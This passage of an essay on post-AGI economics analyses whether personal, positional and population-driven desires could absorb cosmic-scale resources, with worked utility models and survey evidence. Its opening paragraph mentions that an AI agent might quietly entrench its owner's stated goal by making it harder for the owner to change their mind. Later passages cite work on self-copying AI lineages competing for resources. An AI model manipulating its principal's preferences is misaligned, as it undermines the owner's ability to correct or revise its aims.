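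The effect of AI advice depends on what the adviser is trying to do. *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics* (2026) warns that AI systems can shape the preferences they serve, for instance by making persuasion more personal and consumption easier. An AI agent might faithfully pursue a goal its owner once stated while gradually making it harder for the owner to change their mind, so that a passing wish for more galaxies could become permanent. An adviser could also help a client notice that the thousandth galaxy had given them nothing. MacAskill and Moorhouse point out that politicians today choose advisers who broadly share their outlook and ask them how to carry it out. If people who collect galaxies do the same, their advisers will mostly help them acquire more.

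Linear personal desires seem possible but unproven. I expect few people to start out with a strictly linear desire, and more to have wants that fade slowly as they get more and have never had room to grow. Reflection gives some of those people a way to keep their wants from fading, but there is no strong reason to think that most of them would use it.

### Where self-interest ends

Someone could want shrines to themselves for religious reasons, even though the desire seems to be a self-interested concern with their own standing. They might sincerely believe that they are a prophet and that each shrine to them honours God. They might say that they want the shrines for God's sake and would build them even if nobody ever admired the prophet. One test is whether they would be equally pleased with shrines to another prophet who taught the same things. If they would be, the desire is religious,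 but if they would feel cheated, it is at least partly about themselves.

The desire for colonies of people who live by one's own culture is even harder to classify. MacAskill and Moorhouse distinguish between wanting to do whatever is best and wanting a particular thing that one believes is best. Only someone with the first motive would change course on learning that something else was better. A founder's desire is altruistic if they would switch to another culture on learning that people lived better under it. It is ideological if they would not switch but would be just as happy for a stranger to set up the colonies. It is partly self-interested if the colonists must be the founder's own descendants or must remember the founder's name. Many real founders would probably fit more than one of these descriptions.

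Forethought places these desires on a spectrum that runs from copies of oneself, to societies that share one's nationality, culture or ideology, to societies of human-like minds, and finally to whatever is objectively most valuable, if anything is. The number of other people who share the desire varies along the spectrum, but a person can want any of these things without limit.

The abundance argument fails whether a founder spends a fortune on shrines or on colonies they would never reconsider funding. But the colonists might have good lives even if the founder cared only about the culture, while an empty shrine has no inhabitants to benefit.

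## Desires that are limited for each person but unlimited for the group

Suppose two people, Ada and Ben, each own a share of the cosmos, and each wants at least one more galactic-scale art installation than the other. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* gives this kind of rivalry as an example of a personal desire that could use up enormous resources. Each desire is limited on its own, since a single installation would satisfy Ada completely if Ben had none. But Ben would then need two, Ada would need three, and so on. They can't both be satisfied, because they can't each have more than the other. They would keep building until one of them ran out of resources or gave up.

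A desire is collectively unbounded if each person's demand is limited, given what others have, but the group's total demand is not. For example, if Ada and Ben each want to own more galaxies than the other, Ada would stop acquiring them once Ben had stopped and she was ahead. By contrast, a collector with a linear desire for galaxies would keep acquiring them even if nobody else existed.

### The idea of positional goods

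*A Losing Game*, Drissen's paper on competition for relative position, opens with Karl Marx's 1849 remark that a small house is good enough while the neighbouring houses are equally small, but if a palace goes up beside it, "the little house shrinks into a hut". Thorstein Veblen named conspicuous consumption in 1899, and Keynes separated relative needs from absolute ones in 1930. Yet economists mostly kept modelling people who care only about their own consumption. The legal scholar Richard McAdams described this in *Relative Preferences* (1992) as a long series of postponements.

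The economist Fred Hirsch introduced the term "positional good" in *Social Limits to Growth* (1976). As Drissen explains, Hirsch meant things that economic growth cannot make more plentiful, such as Rembrandt's paintings or leadership jobs, so people's access to them depends on their income relative to everyone else's. Many philosophers now follow Harry Brighouse and Adam Swift (2006), who use the term for goods whose value to their owner depends on how much of them other people have. Art installations are positional in this later sense. Ada and Ben can always build more, but each one that Ben builds makes Ada's collection worth less to her.

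Hirsch called positional competition a zero-sum game, in which the winners gain exactly what the losers lose. Drissen argues that this is rarely true of goods that are positional in the later sense, and prefers the term "win-lose". One side can gain only at the other's expense, but the gains and losses need not be equal. If Ada and Ben each build a hundred installations, neither is ahead, and both have lost whatever else they could have done with the resources. Hirsch recognized this waste: "If everyone stands on tiptoe, no one sees better." McAdams compares it to an arms race, in which each side's spending can cancel all the advantage the other hoped to gain.

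Robert Frank developed the point in the 1980s with models in which people care about their rank in visible consumption. In *Cardinal Sins* (2021), the economist Ed Hopkins credits him with arguing that the pursuit of position is a social dilemma, in which choices that are sensible for each person leave the group worse off.

Most goods are only partly positional. A house keeps out the rain however large the neighbours' houses are, so growth can still do a lot for people who want better housing. *Positional Goods and Social Equality* distinguishes such goods from those that consist entirely in holding a position, such as status, for which growth is no remedy. *Evolutionary Considerations Against a Plastic Utopia* (2025), a blog post on Nick Bostrom's book about a future of plenty, treats positional goods as an exception to people's almost total control over their surroundings in that future,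 since no technology can let everyone come first in a contest.

### Rank, gap and ratio

Wanting more than others can mean wanting a higher rank, a larger gap or a larger ratio. Suppose Ada has 11 installations and Ben has 10. If both double their collections, Ada's rank and the ratio stay the same, but her lead grows from one installation to two. If both instead add ten, she keeps her rank and her lead of one, but the ratio falls from 1.1 to 1.05.

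Hopkins knows of perhaps only one study that directly tests whether people care about rank or distance. In that study, Brown and colleagues (2008) found that a model combining the two fitted their data best. Real rivals may therefore have mixed motives, but it helps to treat the three forms separately because they lead people to spend very different amounts as they get richer.

In the examples below, each person divides their wealth between ordinary consumption, x, and display, z, which is whatever they use to outdo a rival. The rival's display is z̄.

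### Wanting a larger gap

Suppose each person's satisfaction is

U = ln(x) + 1 − e^(−(z − z̄)/10).

The terms after ln(x) represent satisfaction from being ahead. Their sum is 0 when the rivals are level, 0.63 at a lead of 10 and 0.99 at a lead of 46, and it never exceeds 1. The marginal utility of ordinary consumption is 1/x. The marginal utility of display is (1/10)e^(−(z − z̄)/10), which depends only on the size of the lead.

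Someone with a wealth of 1,000 whose rival displays nothing will spend about 46 on display, since both marginal utilities are then about 0.001. With a wealth of 1 million, they would spend only about 115, so this person seems easy to satisfy when considered alone.

If the rival has the same wealth of 1,000 and the same tastes, the rival's best reply to a display of 46 is about 91, and the first person's best reply to that is about 135. Each is trying to be about 45 ahead, but the lead each wants shrinks as less is left for ordinary consumption. Spending settles where neither person wants to change it, and because the two are alike, they end up level. The marginal utility of display is then exactly 1/10, so each keeps 10 for ordinary consumption and spends 990 on display.

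If both have 2,000 instead, each still keeps 10 and spends 1,990 on display. With 1 million, each spends 999,990. All further wealth goes to display and neither gets ahead of the other, so their satisfaction stays at ln(10), or 2.3. If neither spent anything on display, it would be 6.9 with a wealth of 1,000 and 13.8 with 1 million. Both would therefore gain from an agreement to spend less on display.

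The result depends on the rivals being about equally rich. If one has 2,000 and the other 1,000, the richer one spends about 1,045 on display and keeps 955, because a lead of about 46 is enough. The rival's budget limits what the richer person needs to spend. *Status, Affluence, and Inequality* (2009) similarly reports that when people care about rank, wider income gaps can reduce the competition between them. An owner with no close rival could satisfy a positional desire cheaply, so positional demand grows without limit only if at least two close rivals get rich together.

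The poorer rival in this example keeps only about 0.1 for ordinary consumption because of a questionable assumption that the pleasure of being ahead is capped at 1 while the pain of being behind has no limit. Under that assumption, no amount of comfort could make up for falling far enough behind. If being hopelessly behind instead reduced satisfaction by only 1 unit, a person with 1,000 who gave up the contest would get ln(1,000) − 1, or 5.9, much more than the 2.3 they would get by spending 990 on display to stay level. The best and worst positions would then differ by only 2 units, so nobody with 1,000 would let their ordinary consumption fall below 1,000/e², or about 135. They would spend at most 86% of their wealth on display, and the same limit would apply at every level of wealth.

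Hopkins shows that people who enjoy being ahead and dislike being behind will, under fairly general conditions, spend more on display when others do. But he notes that if satisfaction rises in a straight line with the gap, what others spend does not affect a person's choice. Such a person would buy just as much display with no rival at all, and would in effect have a linear personal desire.

People can also get ahead of a rival by holding the rival back. Long and Wang (2008), in *Conspicuous Consumption and Resource Exploitation*, study envious people who know they can affect what others consume by running down a stock of natural resources. The formula above leaves this out because it assumes each person treats the rival's display as fixed.

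### Wanting a larger ratio

For someone who cares about the ratio, suppose that

U = ln(x) + b·ln(z/z̄),

where b measures how strongly they care. The marginal utilities are 1/x and b/z, which are equal when z = bx. The person therefore spends a share b/(1 + b) of their wealth on display. If b is 1/4, they spend 20%, which is 200 out of 1,000 or 200 million out of 1 billion.

The rival's display makes this person less satisfied but does not change how they spend. The logarithm of z/z̄ is ln(z) − ln(z̄), and they have no control over the second term. More display by one person therefore does not prompt the other to display more, and someone whose rival spends ten times as much still spends 20%. A donor who gives away 5% of any budget follows the same pattern. Total display grows without limit as wealth grows, but it never crowds out ordinary consumption.

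### Wanting a higher rank

Rank can be modelled as a contest. Suppose n equally rich rivals compete for one title, such as leading patron of galactic art, and each person's chance of winning is their share of all the display. Let V be what the title is worth to each of them, measured in resources. If the others together spend Z, someone who spends z wins on average zV/(z + Z) and pays z. Their best choice makes VZ/(z + Z)² equal to 1. When all the rivals spend the same amount, this gives

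z = V(n − 1)/n².

As the number of rivals grows from two to ten, each rival's spending falls from 25% of V to 9%, but their total spending rises from 50% of V to 90%.

The title's value in resources, V, rises as people get richer, even if they enjoy winning no more than before. If the title adds s units of satisfaction, V is s divided by the marginal utility of ordinary consumption, which is the satisfaction the winner would otherwise have got from each unit of resources. If ordinary consumption is x and its marginal utility is 1/x, V is sx, so the title is worth ten times as much to people who consume ten times as much. Two rivals for whom s is 1 each spend x/4 on display and x on ordinary consumption, so display takes 20% of their wealth however rich they are.

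If ordinary consumption loses its appeal faster than this, display takes a growing share of wealth as people get richer. Suppose the marginal utility of consumption is 1/x², where x is the amount consumed, and the title adds 0.04 units of satisfaction. Two rivals with a wealth of 11 each spend 1 on display, or 9%. With 200 each they spend 100, or 50%, and with 11,000 each they spend 10,000, or 91%. The share rises because the consumption they give up matters less to them, while their desire for the title stays the same.

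In a passage that Drissen quotes, Hirsch described a similar pattern in the labour market, where he expected people whose material wants were better satisfied to devote more resources to getting a superior job. *Polycentric Status Contests* (2025), a paper on the types of positional good, claims more generally that positional contests become more prominent as societies grow richer and meet their basic needs.

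When people compete for a single title, each person's spending falls to roughly V/n as the group grows, so a billion people competing to be the richest person alive would each spend almost nothing on it. But people mostly compare themselves with those around them. *Large Economies with Social Types* (He, Sun and colleagues, 2026) considers it implausible that anyone in a large society compares themselves with every other individual, and instead uses benchmarks for groups such as neighbourhoods and occupations. A civilisation with many small groups would have many titles to compete for.

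*Allocating Positional Goods* (Xiao, 2026) defines a person's status as the share of people ranked below them plus half the share tied with them. If everyone takes part, average status is always one half, no matter how much people spend competing for it.

### Rivalry alongside a wish to give

People who compete for status may also want to improve the world. Suppose two rivals have 1 billion units of wealth each. Their satisfaction from ordinary consumption grows logarithmically, and each unit they give away always adds one millionth of a unit of satisfaction. Without rivalry, each would keep 1 million units for ordinary consumption and give away the rest. The table shows how much each would spend on display.

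| Form of rivalry | Display if they have no wish to give | Display if they also have the wish to give |
|---|---|---|
| Gap, with no limit to the pain of being behind | 999,999,990 | 999,999,990 |
| Gap, with the pain limited to 1 unit | At most 865 million | At most 2 million |
| Ratio, with b = 1/4 | 200 million | 250,000 |
| Rank, with a title worth 1 unit of satisfaction | 200 million | 250,000 |

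Someone who cares about the gap between their display and a rival's, and whose pain at falling behind has no limit, gives nothing away. They would start giving at a lead of about 115 units, where another unit of display adds no more satisfaction than a gift. That lead is trivial to someone with a billion units, but two rivals cannot both have it, so each keeps building until only 10 units are left for ordinary consumption. When the rivals are level, the next unit of display adds a tenth of a unit of satisfaction, so they would give only if a gift added more than that.

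In the other cases, the wish to give limits rivalry. If the best and worst positions differ by only 2 units of satisfaction, a person would never spend more than 2 million on display, because giving that money away would be worth more to them than any improvement in position. V also stops rising, because once people have a use for their wealth that does not fade, the resources they spend on a title stop losing value to them.

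*Paretotopian Goal Alignment* suggests that a vast increase in absolute resources can soften conflict over status to some degree. This is true for rivals whose stakes are limited and who care about something else without limit, but not for those who find falling behind endlessly worse. Such people are probably rare, since most people who lose a contest for status eventually find something else to do. But for people without a wish to give that never fades, even a mild concern for rank or ratio can take a constant or growing share of any fortune.

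### Status spending in richer societies

Hopkins and Kornienko (2004), in *Running to Keep in the Same Place*, model people with different incomes who care about their rank in the consumption of one positional good. In equilibrium, everyone spends more on that good than is efficient. In a richer society, almost everyone spends more on it, and people are less satisfied at each level of income. In the paper's 2002 version, people in a richer society also spend a higher proportion of their income on it.

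The comparison is between people with the same income in two societies, so it doesn't show that growth makes everyone worse off. Someone on $50,000 ranks lower when their neighbours are richer, so they have more people to catch up with. But growth normally raises that person's income too. *Status, Affluence, and Inequality* finds that if all incomes rise and become at least as widely dispersed as before, everybody can be better off. People may therefore waste a larger share of their income competing for status and still gain from growth.

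### Growth that turns towards status goods

Hirsch thought people competed for a fixed supply of positional goods. *Status Effects and Negative Utility Growth* (Cooper, García-Peñalosa and Funk, 2001) studies an economy in which firms keep improving these goods. In an earlier version with the same title, Cooper and García-Peñalosa (1998) point out that working clothes, sports shoes and two-way radios became status items in the form of designer jeans, trainers and mobile phones.

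In the 1998 model, people divide their spending between a normal good, which is useful in itself, and a status good. They compare themselves with each member of a peer group of N people with the same income. For every member who has less of the status good they gain w units of satisfaction, and for every member who has more they lose w. Each person picks an amount at random from a range, because rivals could narrowly outbid any predictable amount. The average share of income that they spend on the status good is

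1 − (1 − e^(−K))/K, where K = 2(N − 1)w.

If w is 1, two people who compare themselves only with each other spend 57% of their income on the status good, and people in a group of eleven spend 95%. These shares are the same at every level of income. Spending per person rises with the number of rivals because everyone a person overtakes counts, whereas in the contest for a single title it fell.

The share rises over time because firms can increase w, either by inventing more prestigious products or by advertising existing ones. As people spend more on status goods, improving them becomes more profitable, so researchers move away from normal goods until none still work on them. Each rise in w makes people worse off, because they give up more of the normal good and on average rank no higher. In a group of eleven, a rise of 0.1 in w lowers each person's satisfaction by 1 unit. In the long run,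 satisfaction falls at a steady average rate, even though research never stops.

Cooper and García-Peñalosa call this result extreme and say it reflects their choice of utility function. With other functions, satisfaction could rise, stay level or fall in the long run, although it would always grow more slowly than it could. They also assume that w can rise forever, so people can always come to care more about a comparison. This matters for rivals who also want to give, because the limit on what they spend on display depends on how much satisfaction is at stake. New status goods could therefore raise the limit even if greater wealth did not.

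Funk (1996), in *Economic Possibilities for the Grandchildren of John Maynard Keynes*, starts from Keynes's premises that absolute needs can be satisfied and relative needs cannot, and reaches a similar conclusion. In Funk's model, innovators choose whichever improvement is most profitable. As people's absolute needs are met, the profit from serving them better shrinks towards zero, but the profit from better status goods never falls below a certain level, because somebody is always at or below the average and will pay to move up. Innovation outside status goods, including labour-saving innovation, therefore stops, even though people could still have gained from it.

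In one of Funk's examples, people care about how the quality of what they consume compares with the average. Quality rises forever and nobody becomes more satisfied, although everyone would have preferred cheaper production and less work. In another, well-fed people compete over high-quality food. All innovation goes into that food, and unskilled workers stay hungry even though better methods could have fed everyone. Keynes seems to have assumed that rivalry would matter only after absolute needs were met. Funk replies that some people's relative needs become important before other people's absolute needs are met, and can then prevent those absolute needs from being met.

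Funk also constructs examples with the same failures but no rivalry, in which people have insatiable absolute needs. In his model, the failures depend on whether a need can be satisfied, whatever its source. He adds that prices and purchases alone would not reveal which kind of need was driving growth. An observer could not tell whether Ada was a rival or a collector from her spending on installations, and would have to see what she did when Ben stopped.

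Both growth models are about where research goes, so they may have little relevance to a civilisation that has already discovered nearly everything useful. Its members would still have to decide how to divide their resources, as the rivals in the simpler examples do.

### Satiable people in growing numbers

A group's total demand can also grow without limit if the number of members keeps rising, even if each member is easy to satisfy. Keynes allowed for this by making his forecast conditional on no large rise in population.

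Suppose everyone alive used a million times as much power as people do today and wanted no more. They would still use a tiny fraction of the Sun's output. If the population then grew by 1% a year and use per person stayed the same, it would need the Sun's whole output after about 1,700 years, and all the starlight in the reachable universe after a little over 6,000 years.

Nobody could collect the starlight that quickly, because even a ship travelling at the speed of light would not have left the Milky Way by then. Once settlers had spread 10,000 light years in every direction, expanding at light speed would add only about 0.03% a year to the volume they controlled. If their population grew faster than that, each person's share would keep shrinking, unless they had left resources unused earlier.

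Ordinary births do not seem to be leading to unlimited population growth, since demographers expect world population to peak before the end of this century. Digital minds could multiply much faster. The AI researcher Beren Millidge, in *Transcript of Beren Millidge's Keynote at The Post-AGI Workshop* (2025), discusses the worry that AI systems, which can copy themselves very quickly, could end up in extreme Malthusian competition, where numbers grow until each member has barely enough to survive.

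Population growth and rivalry undermine different parts of the abundance argument. The argument assumes that people are millions of times richer than today, but in a Malthusian world most would not be. Rivals can each be enormously rich and still have nothing to spare. When two equally matched rivals double their display, nobody is better satisfied, whereas doubling a satiable population means that twice as many people have what they want, provided that resources keep pace.

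A limit on births or copying would stop population growth from increasing demand, but it would not stop rivalry, which needs only two people. Population growth and rivalry can also combine. If two families each want more descendants than the other, both will keep growing even if every descendant would be content with very little.

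## When status spending uses up resources and when it only changes owners

The models of rivalry measure how much people spend on display, but spending a resource doesn't always use it up. Suppose Ada and Ben each own 1,000 stars, and each will commit up to 900 of them to outdoing the other. Depending on how they compete, all 2,000 stars could remain available for other purposes, or only 200.

### Bidding, building and owning

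Suppose Ada and Ben both want an original painting that Cleo owns. They bid against each other until Ben drops out at 900 stars, and Ada pays Cleo that amount. Ada now has the painting and 100 stars, Ben still has his 1,000, and Cleo has gained 900. The stars have changed owners, but nobody has used up any matter or energy. Bidding for a famous site on Earth would work the same way.

What happens to Ada's 900 stars now depends on what Cleo wants. If she has few personal wants left and would like to improve the world, the rivalry has given her the resources to do it. If she has a rival of her own, she may spend the stars trying to outdo that person.

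The price of something in fixed supply, such as a painting or a title, rises with the wealth of the bidders. Suppose satisfaction from ordinary consumption is logarithmic and owning the painting adds 0.1 units. A bidder with wealth W will then pay up to W(1 − e^(−0.1)), or about 9.5% of their wealth. If all the bidders become a million times richer, the price rises a millionfold, but keeping the painting takes no more resources than before.

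If Ada and Ben instead compete by building monuments, and each uses up the fuel of 900 stars, they have 200 stars left between them and neither is ahead. Nobody else gets the 1,800 stars they used up, and a later truce cannot bring the fuel back. Building fleets of ships or galaxy-sized works of art would have the same effect.

They could also compete over who owns more stars. Each might then live on 100 and leave 900 untouched. Nobody can use the 1,800 idle stars for anything else while the contest lasts. A truce would release them, but with less fuel than they had at the start. Stars burn fuel whether or not anyone collects their light, so a star like the Sun left idle for a billion years wastes roughly a tenth of the energy it will ever give off.

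The loss from this kind of contest depends on what counts as owning. A landlord can own a city district while thousands of people live there, and Ada could let settlers use her stars as long as she kept the title. But if she prizes untouched stars, or fears that settlers would eventually claim them, she would leave them unused.

Even a contest for a fixed prize can use up resources. If Cleo gave the painting to whoever lobbied her hardest, both rivals would spend resources on lobbying and the loser would get nothing back. Economists call this rent-seeking, which means trying to capture existing wealth instead of creating more. *The Importance of Social Status in a Rent-Seeking Society* (2024) models people who can gain status either through productive work or through a contest that only redistributes wealth. The effect of a stronger concern for status depends partly on how many people compete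 and how secure their property is. Nobody has secure property in other galaxies yet, so rivals might waste a lot of resources claiming galaxies they never use.

### What would still be scarce

In *Deep Utopia*, Bostrom (2024) imagines a "solved world" in which human labour is obsolete and people can reshape human nature. In a review, the philosopher Matthew Hammerton (2024) explains that this goes further than an end to scarcity, because AI could do almost anything better than a person could, including that person's own self-improvement. Bostrom's main concern is what purpose people would find in such a life.

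Bostrom recognises that positional goods are an exception to this abundance. In its review, *If AI advances mean machines can do the work*, The Economist reports that he sees some competition as a failure of coordination, much as Frank did. It adds that land would remain limited, so housing could absorb much of people's wealth in a world with superhuman AI but no space travel. To the extent that buyers were bidding up the price of existing land, their spending would transfer wealth to landowners. The Economist also suggests that the growth in positional spending that Hirsch described may continue. But positional goods can take a growing share of spending without using a growing share of matter or energy, as the auction for the painting shows.

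In *Evolutionary Considerations Against a Plastic Utopia*, posted in July 2025, Schwitzgebel replies that Bostrom underplays how positional goods and control over other people limit abundance. He argues that evolution needs only differing rates of reproduction and inherited traits that affect them. The first advanced AI system that can copy itself and pass on a stable design will start a lineage. If its descendants multiply faster than they die, the lineage will grow exponentially, and competition will begin once there are several lineages or one branches. Even beings with no interest in reproducing will then have to compete for resources with those that do, so someone who wants to turn a mountain into candy may find that ten thousand other superintelligences want to use it differently.

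Schwitzgebel expects futures without reproductive competition to be unstable, because one exponentially growing lineage is enough to start it. He does not predict that the competition will be hostile, since evolution often rewards cooperation.

This argument gives a strong reason to doubt that resources would stay plentiful if anyone could copy themselves freely, but it is mostly about population growth, not status. Evolution might even reduce wasteful display, because a lineage that used its energy to build monuments would have less for descendants, unless the monuments won it mates or allies. The argument also assumes that nobody could stop the first lineage to copy itself freely, but a civilisation with firm control over copying might be able to.

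Control over others is harder to supply than a painting or a monument. Hanson finds that Bostrom's *Deep Utopia* also neglects the desires for honour and for enjoying the laments of the people one has conquered. A person with such wants could use resources to create obedient subjects, but they may not satisfy someone who wants to defeat an equal.

### Paying for human time

The economist Alex Imas, in *What will be scarce?* (2026), expects rich people's demand to move towards things that machines cannot supply. When AI makes ordinary goods cheap, people's real incomes rise, and they spend more on what he calls the relational sector, where customers pay partly for a human's involvement. The sector includes teachers, therapists, live performers and bespoke tailors.

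Imas compares the change with the decline of farming, which employed about 40% of American workers in 1900 and employs less than 2% today. As incomes grew, people spent the extra money on other things because they could eat only so much. Comin, Lashkari and Mestieri, whom he cites, attribute over 75% of such shifts between sectors to rising incomes and about a quarter to changes in relative prices. Imas expects demand for relational goods to be especially hard to satisfy because people want them partly for status and exclusivity, a claim he supports with experiments.

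If Imas is right, much future status spending will use very few cosmic resources. The bodies of all 8.2 billion people alive today use 100 watts each, which totals about one part in 500 trillion of the Sun's output. Ada could pay a tailor a galaxy for a hand-stitched suit, and the tailor could still use the whole galaxy. If most rich people wanted suits and had no use for more galaxies, galaxies would be cheap relative to suits, and a tailor who wanted to improve the world could buy many of them.

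Imas is mainly predicting where people in rich countries will work and spend as AI spreads, and he says in a footnote that land, energy and computing power may also absorb a great deal of income. Philip Trammell, whose own essay Imas discusses, raises a more serious objection in a comment. Since the Dark Ages, the rich seem to have spent a larger share than the poor on human-made goods, and people are now hundreds of times richer. Yet the share of spending that goes to human performers is still close to zero, presumably because people kept inventing other things to buy. That could happen again, and some of the new things could need far more energy than a suit.

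Human time might also stop being scarce. If people could copy themselves, a famous tailor could have a billion copies at work, and only buyers who insisted on the original would still compete for an appointment.

Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, reach a conclusion about work similar to Imas's. They argue that machines can take over any task whose results people can measure, and that the price of the task will fall towards the cost of computing power. They expect part of the remaining human work to be in a "non-measurable economy", where value rests on status, human connection and coordination. They also expect proof of origin to become more valuable. Status goods would need it because a buyer may be unable to tell a handmade suit from a perfect imitation. *Economic Policy Challenges for the Age of AI* (2024) likewise notes that people care about originals partly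 because originals are scarce and therefore status symbols.

However, human involvement is only one way to make something exclusive. Automation could let anyone build a beautiful monument, but very few people could get the resources for one that used up ten galaxies. Someone who wants what others can't have could therefore choose something with a rare history or something enormous, probably depending on what the people they want to impress admire.

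People have less reason to build for status far from home, because news travels no faster than light. A rival on Earth would wait about 2.5 million years to see a monument in the Andromeda galaxy, but a title deed held on Earth could impress the same rival today. People who want to enjoy their rank soon are therefore more likely to compete for distant galaxies by owning them than by building in them, which would leave most of the resources intact but possibly idle.

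### Many ladders instead of one

Rivalry would also use fewer resources if people competed in many separate hierarchies. In *Polycentric Status Contests*, the economist Vlad Tarko models how suppliers respond when the price of a positional good changes. If only one club confers high standing, for example, its fees will rise until somebody can profit by founding another. The model predicts that markets will tend to split the worst positional goods into competing status hierarchies, make some positional goods disappear, and turn the most damaging contests into more beneficial competitions for prestige. Governments, by contrast, often try to prop up a single hierarchy.

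Splitting a contest into smaller ones can lower or raise total spending, depending on how much the contenders value the smaller titles. In the contest model, 100 equally rich people competing for one title worth 100 stars to each of them spend 99 stars in total. If they split into 50 pairs and each pair competes for a title worth 2 stars to each contender, they spend 50 in total. If each of the 50 titles is instead worth 100 stars, they spend 2,500. Here the split saves resources only if each small title is worth less than about 4% of the original.

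Keeping a lead takes few resources when no rival is close, so people could also save resources by sorting themselves into groups where they rarely meet close rivals. But someone with no rivals at all has nobody to outrank, so splitting up too far might leave the desire for status unsatisfied.

Wealth is hard to split into separate status hierarchies, because anyone can compare two fortunes. A patron of sculpture and a patron of opera can each believe their own field matters more, but if both care about how many galaxies they own, they are competing with each other.

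Honorary and virtual ranks avoid this problem by rewarding something other than wealth. Interest in chess has grown since a computer beat the world champion in 1997, as The Economist points out, so people still value beating one another at something machines do better. A chess title takes years of practice but almost no energy, and a billionaire cannot simply buy one. Such ranks could satisfy people who want to be admired, but not those who specifically want to be the richest.

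### How things become status symbols

*A Generative Model of Conspicuous Consumption and Status Signaling* (Cross, Grau-Moya and colleagues, 2026) uses a simulation to study how things come to confer status. The team, most of them at Google DeepMind, created 50 simulated shoppers, each run by a language model and given the life story of a fictional person from Los Angeles. For five simulated days, the shoppers bought food, gadgets, clothes and accessories in a market. In one version, they also went on a first date each day and, before talking, learned one thing their partner was wearing.

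Status goods made up 35% of purchases in the version with dates and 21% in the version without them. When Cross and colleagues replaced the real brands with invented ones, the shares were 29% and 18%, so the language model's knowledge of famous names cannot explain the whole effect. In one run with dates, the price of a Beanie Baby rose from $9 to $200, although this small stuffed toy had been included as a cheap alternative to a fashionable doll.

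The team then stopped sellers from raising prices. If agents had wanted the goods because they were getting more expensive, demand should have fallen, but status goods rose to 48% of purchases. Cross and colleagues conclude that seeing and discussing the goods created the demand, and that this demand raised prices.

The experiment shows that a rising price was unnecessary, but not that cost was irrelevant. The luxury goods kept their high starting prices, so owning one could still suggest wealth, and keeping prices from rising also let more agents afford them. The agents were language models, which learn from human writing, so their behaviour is at best indirect evidence about people.

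A further test included "influencer" agents who criticised mainstream luxury goods as inauthentic and praised other items. Bids for a vintage film camera jumped when one group of influencers favoured such goods. If people respond similarly, a society could learn to admire things that use few resources, but the same process could equally make it fashionable to burn stars.

### Why a free badge may prove nothing

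In the standard economic account, a symbol of wealth must cost more than a poorer person would be willing to pay. If a badge meaning "I am rich" were free, poorer people would wear it too, and observers would learn nothing from it. Symbols of taste or membership may not have this problem.

Suppose satisfaction from ordinary consumption is logarithmic and being taken for the richest person in a group adds 0.2 units. Someone with 1,000 stars would pay up to 181 of them for a badge that marks them as the richest, while someone with 100 would pay up to 18. Only the richer person would therefore buy a badge that costs 19 stars, which is 1.9% of their wealth. The badge must cost more when the two are closer in wealth. If the poorer person has 900 stars, they would pay up to 163, so the badge must cost at least 164, or 16.4% of the richer person's wealth.

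Signals that use few resources can still be reliable when a group has another way to stop people faking them. Cross and colleagues give accents, slang and team colours as examples, and explain that people who fake membership risk their reputation if others find out. Similarly, a medal can confer status even if its metal costs very little, because people may be able to check the list of winners.

A public register of who owns which stars could do the same for wealth. It would use almost no resources, and Ada would no longer need to build anything to prove she was richer than Ben. But keeping stars would raise her rank and giving them away would lower it, so the register could replace wasteful building with hoarding.

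A costly signal also need not destroy anything, because it works by showing how much the sender gives up. Ada proves as much about her wealth by paying Cleo 900 stars for a painting, or by giving 900 stars away in public, as she does by burning them. One choice in the simulations was between a $100 donation that put the donor's name on a "Wall of Champions" and an anonymous $20 donation. If people admired gifts as much as monuments, and the register credited Ada with everything she had given away, she and Ben could compete to be the greatest donor, and the stars they spent would go to other people.

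## What people and the very rich want today

No one has yet had wealth on a cosmic scale, so the evidence about open-ended desires comes from surveys, laboratory experiments with small sums, and the few thousand people who already have more money than they could easily spend on themselves.

### How much money an ideal life takes

Economics textbooks commonly say that people's wants are unlimited. To test this, Bain and Bongiorno (2022), in *Evidence from 33 countries challenges the assumption of unlimited wants*, asked 7,860 people to imagine their "absolutely ideal life" and how much money they would want in it. Each person chose one of several hypothetical lotteries, all with the same chance of winning. The prizes ranged from $10,000 to $100 billion, each ten times the one before, and the largest would have made the winner the richest person in the world at the time. Bain (2022), in *How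 much money do people want to achieve their ideal life?*, explains that the study used lotteries because people who are simply asked how much they want may think about the long hours, risky investments or crimes it would take to get it.

Someone with unlimited wants should pick the top prize of $100 billion. Between 8% and 39% of people did, depending on the country. Almost 40% of the Indonesian sample chose it, compared with fewer than 20% in the UK. In 86% of the countries, most people chose $10 million or less, and in India and Russia most chose $1 million or less.

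People who chose the top prize tended to be younger, to live in cities and to value power, success and independence. They were more common in countries where people accept large differences in power and focus more on the group. Gender, education, socioeconomic status and a country's level of economic development made no meaningful difference. Within the range of wealth that exists today, there is no sign that getting richer makes people more or less likely to have unlimited wants.

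Some people may choose the top prize without having unlimited personal wants. Someone who wants only $1 million for themselves could take $100 billion and give the rest away. People who chose the top prize were more likely than others to say they would use the money to help people, although they didn't rank helping others any higher among their values. If some of them meant it, the share of people with unlimited personal wants is smaller than the share who chose $100 billion.

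The people who chose less are also a problem for the abundance argument. Anyone whose desire to do good never fades should want the other $99.99 billion to give away, yet most people passed it up. Taken at face value, their answers suggest that $10 million would meet their altruistic wants as well as their personal ones, though they may have thought the question was only about their own comforts, or that a huge fortune would spoil an ideal life.

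The lottery also makes only one person rich. Ten million dollars would put most people far ahead of nearly everyone they know, so it could satisfy a positional desire as well as a wish for comfort. If all their neighbours had won $100 billion, some people who asked for $10 million would probably have asked for more.

### The economists' objections

In *Is modern economics built on a lie?*, Bain writes that many economists responded by pointing to work by Richard Easterlin, who used American surveys from 1975 to 1991. In the surveys, people said which of ten goods, such as a second car, nice clothes or a vacation home, they owned and which they wanted. Easterlin found that as incomes rose, people went on wanting about two more goods than they had. He concluded that wants grow as fast as the means to satisfy them.

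Bain and Bongiorno objected that Easterlin had analysed selected groups of respondents and had sometimes used education as a stand-in for income, even though people had reported their incomes. When they repeated the analysis with all respondents and their reported incomes, people with higher incomes had fewer unmet wants, and a substantial proportion had none.

Neither analysis can settle the question, because both rely on a list of only ten goods. Someone who owns nine of them can lack only one, whatever else they would like to buy. Reviewers raised this problem against Bain and Bongiorno, who fairly answered that it applies equally to Easterlin. People in the same surveys were also asked whether they wanted a lot of money, or a job that paid much more than average, and only about half wanted either. The proportion rose between the 1970s and the 1990s, so the desire for wealth seems to depend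 partly on when people live.

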